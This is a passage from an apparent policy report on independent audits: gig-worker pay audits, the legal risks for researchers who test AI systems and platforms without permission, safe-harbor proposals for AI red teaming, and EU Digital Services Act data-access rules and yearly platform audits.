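Pay records can reveal a person's whole income, and Uber's files sometimes covered nearly a decade of a driver's work. A university ethics committee approved the Oxford team's plans, and the team initially processed the data on a single laptop that only one senior member of Worker Info Exchange's staff could access. Calacci and Pentland warn that such safeguards may disappear when workers run these projects without a university. They also concede that the shoppers did not own or control the data they contributed.

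Workers may also fear losing their income. One shopper would not give Gizmodo her surname because she feared reprisals, and another complained on social media that Shipt had removed critics from groups it controlled. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes Brahim Ben Ali, a French Uber driver who helped organise protests in 2019. He says Uber refused or only partly met his requests for data, and later disconnected him from the app without explanation. His account does not prove retaliation, but drivers who hear it may well hesitate to join an audit.

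The shoppers received information about their pay, but no money, in return for their screenshots. Before the text service existed, organisers had spent many hours copying out orders, and afterwards they still had to recruit people and answer questions. Two years later, no group of workers had adopted the tool without a researcher's help. The Uber audit depended just as heavily on Worker Info Exchange, which often had to complain to regulators or hire lawyers before platforms answered its requests.

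### What happened afterwards

Shipt shoppers called a three-day boycott in October 2020 and demanded the return of the old pay formula. Calacci and Pentland's 2022 paper mentions no concession by the company.

FairFare, a similar American project, had more success. It estimates how much of the fares ride-hailing companies keep, and Binns and colleagues credit it with influencing a Colorado law on pay transparency. According to *FareShare* (2025), the state has enforced the law since February 2025. The law entitles drivers to fare information that British drivers had to request and piece together.

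Britain's Trades Union Congress called the Oxford study the most comprehensive evidence on the subject in the country, and has campaigned for a ban on dynamic pricing. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International, which organised the audit, has sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It argues that Uber's pay system breaks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and is seeking compensation. Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth, a commercial funder, agreed to pay for the case.

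For the lawsuit, the organisation hired the economics consultancy Oxera, which estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. This estimate does not confirm the Oxford results, because one side in the lawsuit is paying Oxera and the estimate covers changes Uber made before February 2023. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

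Earlier disputes over Uber's dismissal of drivers suggest that the law can impose large penalties on the company, but getting an explanation from it has been harder. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for letting software dismiss drivers. The drivers' union ADCU reports that an appeal court ordered Uber in April 2023 to explain how it had made an automated decision to dismiss two drivers. Uber did not comply, and a court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

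## Outside researchers and the legal risk of testing without permission

The Uber drivers had a legal right to see their own records, but someone who wants to test a hiring website or a chatbot from outside usually has no comparable right, and the company's terms of service may forbid the test. In March 2020, the month Northeastern University signed its contract with pymetrics, two of the computer scientists who audited the company, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, were waiting for a federal court to decide whether testing other hiring sites without permission would be a crime.

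### What a tester risks

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so American law matters most here.

| Risk | Who can act | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | The company | Damages or a court order to stop |
| Computer misuse law | The company or prosecutors | Damages, a fine or prison |
| Copyright rules on bypassing technical protection | The company or prosecutors | Damages, and criminal penalties if the act was wilful and for profit |
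| Account suspension | The company, without going to court | Loss of access to the system |
| A lawsuit on any ground | Anyone who sues | Legal fees, even if the tester wins |

Terms of service are a contract that a user normally accepts by opening an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. The image-generator company Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

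The main computer misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under it. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, may have nothing to do with security. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

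Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In 2024 it recommended against a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that researchers were hindered mainly by companies' control over accounts and platforms, which an exemption would not change. Congress could still act, but for now AI researchers have to rely on the security exemption, which may not fit their work.

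Suspending an account is the easiest response for a company. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its software plagiarised images, and did not refund the subscriptions, which soon added up to hundreds of dollars. Researchers often need the same account for other projects, so one suspension can interrupt several studies.

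*Testing the Black Box* (2026), which examines health chatbots, warns that researchers who run large tests through a chatbot's public website risk account termination, legal threats and lawsuits. They can often get official access through an API, which lets other software connect to the chatbot, but the chatbot may behave differently there because the API may leave out the user's history or some safety filters.

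It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent, because researchers rarely publish studies they have abandoned. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledge that these left out anyone the risks had deterred altogether. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop that year at which Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection.

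Even a small risk can reasonably deter someone who would have to bear it alone. Suppose a researcher sees a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend. The expected cost is $5,000, which a large university could absorb, but a freelance researcher with $20,000 in savings would face a 1% chance of financial ruin for a study that may not earn any money.

### Sandvig v. Barr

Wilson and Mislove wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies, label them as fictitious to avoid misleading real users, and compare the rankings, but the websites' terms prohibited false information. In June 2016 the two researchers, two colleagues and a journalism organisation sued the government, arguing that the CFAA violated their right to free speech if it made such research a crime.

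The government replied that the researchers faced no real threat because it had issued guidance against such prosecutions and they had already done similar work. But a senior Justice Department official testified that a prosecution was not impossible, and Mislove said he worried about exposing his students to one. Judge John Bates allowed the case to continue.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on 27 March 2020, Judge Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A user must get past a real barrier, such as a password check, without authorization. Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people too little warning of what could send them to prison. Treating violations as crimes would also risk "turning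 each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the planned research was legal, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question.

The researchers got most of what they wanted, and ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* page lists the case as a victory. But Bates noted that breaking a website's terms could still have civil consequences, and ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in Van Buren v. United States, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to access. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised.

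### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University never reached a court. The NYU Ad Observatory studied political advertising using volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them. According to Common Dreams (2021), the extension also collected usernames, links to profiles, and Facebook's explanation of why the user was seeing each ad.

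Shortly before the 2020 election, Facebook sent the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, a letter demanding that they stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its data tools (Bloomberg, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, 2021). Edelson said this happened hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but its letter shows that it had objected to the extension for months. Edelson also said, in a statement reprinted by Flux (2021), that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost the access to data they had through the project.

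Facebook said it had acted because the researchers had collected data by unauthorised means, and to protect people's privacy in line with the privacy programme it ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, FTC official Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that any suggestion that the order had required Facebook to act was inaccurate, as the company had by then acknowledged (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). A US Senate letter (2021) to the company quotes Levine as adding that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

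Facebook's privacy argument had some merit. It had paid a $5 billion fine after an academic's app collected data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it could not easily tell in advance which researchers would be careful. But the NYU team's volunteers had chosen to take part, and Tech Policy Press argued that the people whose data the team had collected without consent were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

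The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, called on Facebook to restore the accounts. The FTC's letter had removed one of Facebook's justifications but did not order the company to do anything. Facebook could stop the researchers' access in a day under its own terms, and the researchers had no tribunal to appeal to.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

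The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that publishes reports on social media. In February 2023 it estimated that Twitter, now X, would earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after taking over the company. X sued CCDH in July 2023 and claimed that the group's reports had driven away advertisers, costing X at least tens of millions of dollars.

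X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. It sued over how CCDH had obtained the data:

- CCDH had used software to copy public posts from the site, which X's terms prohibited.
- CCDH had also used another organisation's login to search posts through Brandwatch, an analytics service. X argued that this broke the CFAA and interfered with its contract with Brandwatch.

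Judge Charles Breyer (2024) dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* on 25 March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that X wanted "to have it both ways" by claiming damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation.

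The decision protects researchers less than it may seem to. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that supported CCDH, X's contract and CFAA claims failed because X did not adequately show that CCDH's activities had caused it losses. A company that could show a direct loss, such as the cost of repairing a server that a researcher had overloaded, might have a stronger case. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute ask for broader protection on appeal, arguing that enforcing a ban on automated collection against public-interest research would be contrary to public policy.

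X appealed. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports X's position that its case is about unlawful access to its data rather than the reports, and that CCDH was engaged in activism rather than journalism. The appeals court heard arguments on 30 September 2026, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X's claims. Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself. Many states have weaker anti-SLAPP laws than California or none at all, so the outcome of a suit like this may also depend on where a company can sue.

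### A safe harbor for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue them under the company's terms of service, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The second, a technical safe harbor, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any the company has suspended by mistake.

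The protection would depend on what people do, so an independent artist could qualify as well as a professor. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the company has listed;
- avoid harming users, disrupting services or destroying data;
- stop and report the problem if they come across other people's private data, and delete any copies;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

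Longpre and colleagues think it matters most that the company not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Under the proposal, a researcher sued by a company could ask a court to decide. For decisions about researchers' accounts, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

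Security researchers have worked under similar rules for decades. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe the usual procedure, in which the finder reports a weakness privately and gives the software company time to fix it before telling the public. They propose an equivalent for AI that would cover more than security. Longpre et al. (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers use standard report forms and follow common rules, that developers run broad disclosure programmes that include a safe harbor, and that a shared system pass reports to every company affected.

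The last proposal deals with flaws that may exist in several companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing channels for reporting flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. The researchers built a single form, with six required fields, that can send a report to many developers and public bodies at once. They consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations promised to connect their systems. They had not yet measured whether the form led to more reports or faster fixes.

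### Which companies have adopted it

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbor from security to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built, offered comprehensive protection.

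In 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, exempts them from conflicting terms, and agrees to confirm their good faith if somebody else sues them. The statement covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws. But it does not expressly promise to restore suspended accounts, and it does not name an independent person to settle disputes.

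CyberScoop said OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects members of its testing network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy lets researchers publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. These arrangements can produce useful findings, but they don't replace a general right to test. In June 2026 *Testing the Black Box* still found no reliable way for researchers to get permission, and *FLARE-AI* said the field still needed safe harbors.

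### Objections to a safe harbor

Companies may fear that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so a company could still sue anyone who broke them. This answer works well for lawsuits, because courts examine conduct afterwards, but less well for suspensions, which companies have to decide on quickly. A developer might, for example, suspend 1,000 accounts a month for seeking dangerous information, including ten that belong to researchers. If it spared everyone who claimed to be doing research, many of the other 990 users would soon make the same claim.

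If a university approved researchers in advance, that would solve much of this problem, because the developer would know which ten accounts not to suspend. The university would also be responsible for any misuse. But it would probably favour its own staff over outsiders such as the artist whom Midjourney suspended. A company should therefore offer both advance approval through universities and a fast appeals process for outsiders.

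A safe harbor could also put users' privacy at risk. The rule that researchers must stop when they find private data covers accidental discoveries, but some research, like the Ad Observatory's, collects personal data on purpose. The company cannot consent on behalf of its users, so its blanket promise would be a poor way to approve such a project. An ethics committee could check what the researchers need to collect and how they will protect it, as one did for the Uber audit.

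Publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it can help attackers. The usual 90-day delay is a sensible compromise for security flaws, and the fixed limit prevents a company from keeping a report secret forever. There is less reason to wait when the flaw is discrimination. If a hiring tool rejects too many women, publishing that fact gives attackers little to exploit, while secrecy means more women apply without knowing about it. A shared reporting system adds another risk, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports itself, but every recipient still has to secure its own copy.

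A safe harbor could leave a victim without compensation if a tester is careless. Suppose a researcher's test disrupts a chatbot that a clinic uses to book appointments, and patients miss their treatment. The developer's promise covers only its own claims, and HackerOne's statement expressly does not bind other parties, so the clinic and the patients could still sue the researcher. But they might win and still recover nothing, because few individual researchers could pay. Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" research, but their model wording does not commit the company to pay anyone's damages. Insurance through a university would fill part of this gap. Independent researchers would need someone to insure them, or rules that keep them away from systems where a mistake could hurt other people.

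A company's promise cannot protect researchers from criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate or possess certain images, including sexual images of children, even to show that a model can produce them. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

### The right to data in Europe

The European Union has given some researchers a legal right instead of relying on companies' promises. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them two ways to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run these services must also commission yearly audits.

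The platform must give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is already public. For internal data, researchers must apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. This is stronger than a voluntary safe harbor, which the company can withdraw.

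Researchers gained a route to internal data only on 29 October 2025. They had been able to access public data for longer, but early experience was poor. That October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their access procedures so burdensome that researchers were often left with partial or unreliable data.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for restricting researchers' access to data, misleading users with "verified" badges and keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements. The Commission found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued CCDH in California for breaking the same kind of term.

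Article 40 would not have helped CCDH, whose disputed reports came out before the rules applied to X. It would also do little for someone in Wilson and Mislove's position. It provides data from very large platforms for research on risks in the EU, but gives no general permission to test a smaller company's hiring software or an AI model that is not part of such a platform.

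## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of the data that large platforms hold. It also requires those platforms to hire an independent firm to audit them every year. The auditor is supposed to conclude whether the company complied with the Act, whereas New York's bias audits report a ratio without a verdict. This conclusion is hard to reach because some of the Act's most important duties do not specify how much a company has to do.

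### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 covers the same very large platforms and search engines as the rules on researchers' access to data. The list in Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*, includes services run by Meta, Google and X, as well as TikTok, the Chinese marketplace AliExpress and the retailer Zalando. In August 2026 the European Commission, which supervises these companies, also designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

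The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The text of the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets some limits:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
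- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the company has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must then publish both the audit report and its own report, although it may remove confidential information.

The duty to reply to an audit improves on voluntary audits. Most of the auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had no commitment from the company to fix anything by a set date. The independence rules are weaker than the duty to reply, because a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year. In Gujarat, limiting auditors to three consecutive years with the same company had not stopped them from reporting falsely.

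### The rules on method

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each duty with "reasonable assurance", which it defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient evidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If auditors can't reach a conclusion, they must explain why in the report.

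Auditors get much better access than those in New York, some of whom had to press software vendors for data. The company must give them access to its data, algorithms, testing environments, staff and premises. Auditors must test the company's internal controls and analyse evidence on every duty. They must test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary.

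The regulation is less clear about the audit criteria. It bars companies from influencing the auditor's methods, but it also requires them to hand over the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, and the auditor has to base the criteria on this information. An auditor who finds that a company meets its own benchmark, but criticizes the benchmark, is supposed to answer "positive with comments", so a company can pass with a questionable benchmark.

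Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reads these rules more strictly, arguing that auditors may use a company's metrics but must interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they are checking whether the company complies with its own view of the law. This fits Article 37, which requires an assessment of compliance with the Act. But the regulation's preamble refers to compliance "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider", which gives some support to auditors who defer to the company.

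### How much reduction is enough?

The problem is clearest in Articles 34 and 35. A platform must identify the systemic risks its service creates, such as risks to public health or elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. One source of risk is the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must compare how the company dealt with a risk before and after each measure, but the regulation does not set a required level of improvement.

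Suppose a video platform finds that it has been recommending extreme dieting videos to teenagers. It changes the recommender system and checks 1,000 teenagers' accounts.

| Accounts | Dieting videos per account each week, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 most exposed | 20 | 25 |
| The other 900 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for all 1,000 | 2,900 | 2,500 |

The total has fallen by about 14%, which meets a benchmark of a 10% reduction. But the teenagers at greatest risk are now worse off, and the platform fails if the benchmark is that no teenager should see more than 15 such videos a week. The Act does not specify which benchmark to use, so an auditor cannot settle the question by confirming the figures in the table. Until the Commission or a court decides, the platform proposes a benchmark and the auditor accepts it or objects.

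### The same duties at YouTube and X

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, and FTI Consulting, a business consultancy, audited X. Each firm had to judge how the platform had assessed and reduced the risks from its recommender system.

| | EY on YouTube | FTI on X |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Reviewed how YouTube scored each risk; compared the recommender system's documentation and code with YouTube's public description | Checked whether X had analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks |
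| Evidence | The risk assessment, internal documents and code | The risk assessment and supporting documents, one of which X said existed but did not produce |
| Conclusion | Nothing negative on Articles 34 and 35 | Negative on analysing the causes of risk and on reducing the risks |

EY's comparison could show that YouTube had described its recommender system accurately, but not that the system had become less harmful. In its *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, explaining that they may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel points out that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms more closely.

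FTI held its client, X, to a stricter standard and found no evidence that it had assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way". Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering whether the posts left online also added to it.

But FTI didn't settle how much risk reduction is enough either. It failed X mainly for gaps in X's analysis, so a platform with the same recommender system and better documentation might have passed. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) makes a similar point about audits that concentrate on documents and internal controls. Holznagel also concedes that X may simply have complied less than YouTube, so the comparison can't show how FTI would have judged YouTube.

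### X changes its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

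Albert argues that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its opinion, as BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to do so. That would be a form of opinion shopping. The sequence of events fits his explanation but doesn't prove X's motive. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence.

X could make the change without anyone's approval because the Act sets a maximum term for auditors but no minimum. A minimum of, for example, three years would stop a company from dropping an auditor after one bad report, though it would also protect lenient auditors. Having an outside body assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would avoid both problems.

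### What the first two rounds found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two complete rounds of audits. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The first-round counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
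| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round instead of 16, most likely because it includes the two reports without an overall opinion, which also contained negative conclusions on individual duties.

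The overall opinions make the audits look harsher than they were. A platform that fails one duty out of 60 gets the same negative opinion as one that fails 40. EY's second-round report on the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), addresses this by dividing negative conclusions into partial compliance and non-compliance.

Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. In the second round, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with so many of its duties, even though BDO had not failed X on any of them. EY had the same problem with Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion.

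The percentages of negative conclusions appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the fall that KPMG describes as a steady improvement could occur even if the platforms changed nothing. For example, auditors might fail platforms on 11 of 100 duties in one year. If the next year they decline to judge five of those 11 because of new investigations and fail the other six again, the share of failed duties drops from 11% to about 6% (six of 95).

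Some of the improvement is probably real. Article 38 requires platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling the user, and negative conclusions on it fell from 22% to zero. Platforms must also keep public archives of advertisements, and negative conclusions on that requirement fell from roughly 63% to 19%.

Auditors were most willing to fail a company when the duty was specific. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% in the first. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, two of 23 platforms failed, seven passed, ten passed with comments, and four received no conclusion. Auditors can check a sample of cases for missing notices, but they have no similar way to tell whether a platform has reduced risk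 enough.

Specific duties did not guarantee a rigorous audit, however. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors assessed eight platforms' tools for labelling paid posts by influencers. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and examined compliance with different degrees of care. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

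### Duties left without an opinion

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect minors, avoid manipulative design, and give researchers access to public data. KPMG reached no conclusion on six of TikTok's duties, most of them the same ones. The Commission was investigating both platforms.

The second round of audits also had gaps. According to KPMG, auditors reached no conclusion on risk reduction in 17% of reports, on the protection of minors in 14%, and on researchers' access to public data in 24%. Most of the gaps at Facebook and Instagram were due to investigations. Zalando's auditors said they did not have enough evidence.

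The practice follows a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The coalition advised auditors that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The Tokyo study group thought a similar fear would keep auditors out of the AI market.

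Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for skipping these duties, and notes that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. The delegated regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion if they explain why, but that rule is for cases in which they can't get enough evidence, and any audit could miss something that a regulator knows. An open investigation is also a good reason to doubt that a company complies, and the regulation calls for more testing when there are reasonable doubts.

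FTI judged X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission's investigation was under way, which showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion during an open case. The investigation began in December 2023, and two years later the Commission had still not ruled on the systemic-risk duties. If auditors withhold judgment until such a case and any appeal are over, the public may go years without an independent opinion on the duties where it would be most useful.

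### Who decides what compliance means

Before any of these reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* argued that large accounting firms would gain much power over the Act. The law requires audits but leaves much of the method open, so the auditors it accepts, rather than politicians and researchers, resolve its ambiguities. The paper warned that the firms' standard procedures could displace more ambitious methods of examining algorithms, or that those methods would be lost amid subcontracting and tight deadlines.

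The paper correctly predicted who would do the audits. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19, and their industry group persuaded most of the market to leave the same kinds of question unanswered. According to Albert, they mostly checked procedures when auditing the vague duties on systemic risk. In at least three first-round audits, for example, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment but did not identify any feature that should have had one. Doing so would have required them to decide what counts as a serious risk.

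The accounting firms decided what an audit would involve, but they often used that position to avoid defining compliance, which in practice let the platforms decide much of what the law required. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report on Facebook left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place in that report where EY rejected Meta's interpretation of the law.

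This arrangement did make the platforms' own definitions public. According to the Facebook report, the company takes handling a user's complaint "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours. It starts to treat someone as a frequent offender after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the person for 24 hours. Disclosure of this threshold allowed Holznagel to criticize it as surprisingly generous to offenders.

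### Are the benchmarks converging?

The best reply to the pessimists is that the audit reports are published. If one platform takes 72 hours to handle complaints and another takes 24, users and regulators can ask the first why it needs longer. When the European Commission explained the delegated regulation, it said the reports would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". The regulation also directs auditors to take account of published audits of similar services. Over several years, the platforms' private definitions could develop into a common standard.

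The second round of audits gives this argument limited support. Platforms improved on several narrow duties, such as describing the main factors their recommender systems use. But KPMG found that the duties on systemic risk were still among those that drew the most comments. It attributed this to their broad and subjective interpretation and called for more guidance. Auditors also had no consistent way of testing whether platforms protected minors.

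The platforms' risk assessments, which the auditors have to judge, did not necessarily improve either. *The Digital Services Act*, by the pro-democracy organisation EPD and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the 2024 and 2025 assessments and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described or dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

The third round began to appear in late 2026, but some companies had not published their reports by 1 December, so it is too early to count the negative opinions. The clearest sign of convergence so far is in how companies address the protection of children. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them, and Snapchat has added the risks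 of children under 13 getting onto the platform and of criminals recruiting minors there.

This common benchmark came from the regulator, not from auditors and platforms gradually learning from each other's reports. Auditors and platforms still don't always agree about what to do. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year in a row. A company can therefore receive the same negative conclusion every year and keep its policy, unless the Commission steps in.

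Even precise figures may be hard to judge without a common benchmark. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all of them. The figure would be about 95% of such videos if users had posted 80 million, but about 25% if they had posted 300 million.

Repeated publication could also spread a low standard. An auditor who sees that every other platform takes 72 hours to answer complaints has little reason to object to a client that does the same. For this reason, Holznagel warned in 2025 against letting the first audits shape later practice.

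ChatGPT's first audit will show how useful the earlier reports are for a different kind of service. Under the delegated regulation, the audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company that the rules apply. The auditor then has up to a year to finish, so the report should be ready around the end of 2027. Google's 2026 risk assessments mention people who turn to AI when thinking about suicide and people who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's auditor can use these assessments to check whether the company has overlooked a risk, but will still need a benchmark to judge whether it has reduced each risk enough.

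## The EU AI Act and its late technical standards

Auditors under the Digital Services Act often had to rely on benchmarks supplied by the platforms they were judging. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to avoid that problem. It sets requirements for risky AI systems, and standards bodies are supposed to define how to check compliance before those requirements apply. Most of the requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but by then the standards bodies had finished only one of the standards the European Commission had requested, and the EU had postponed the requirements.

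### From legal duty to CE mark

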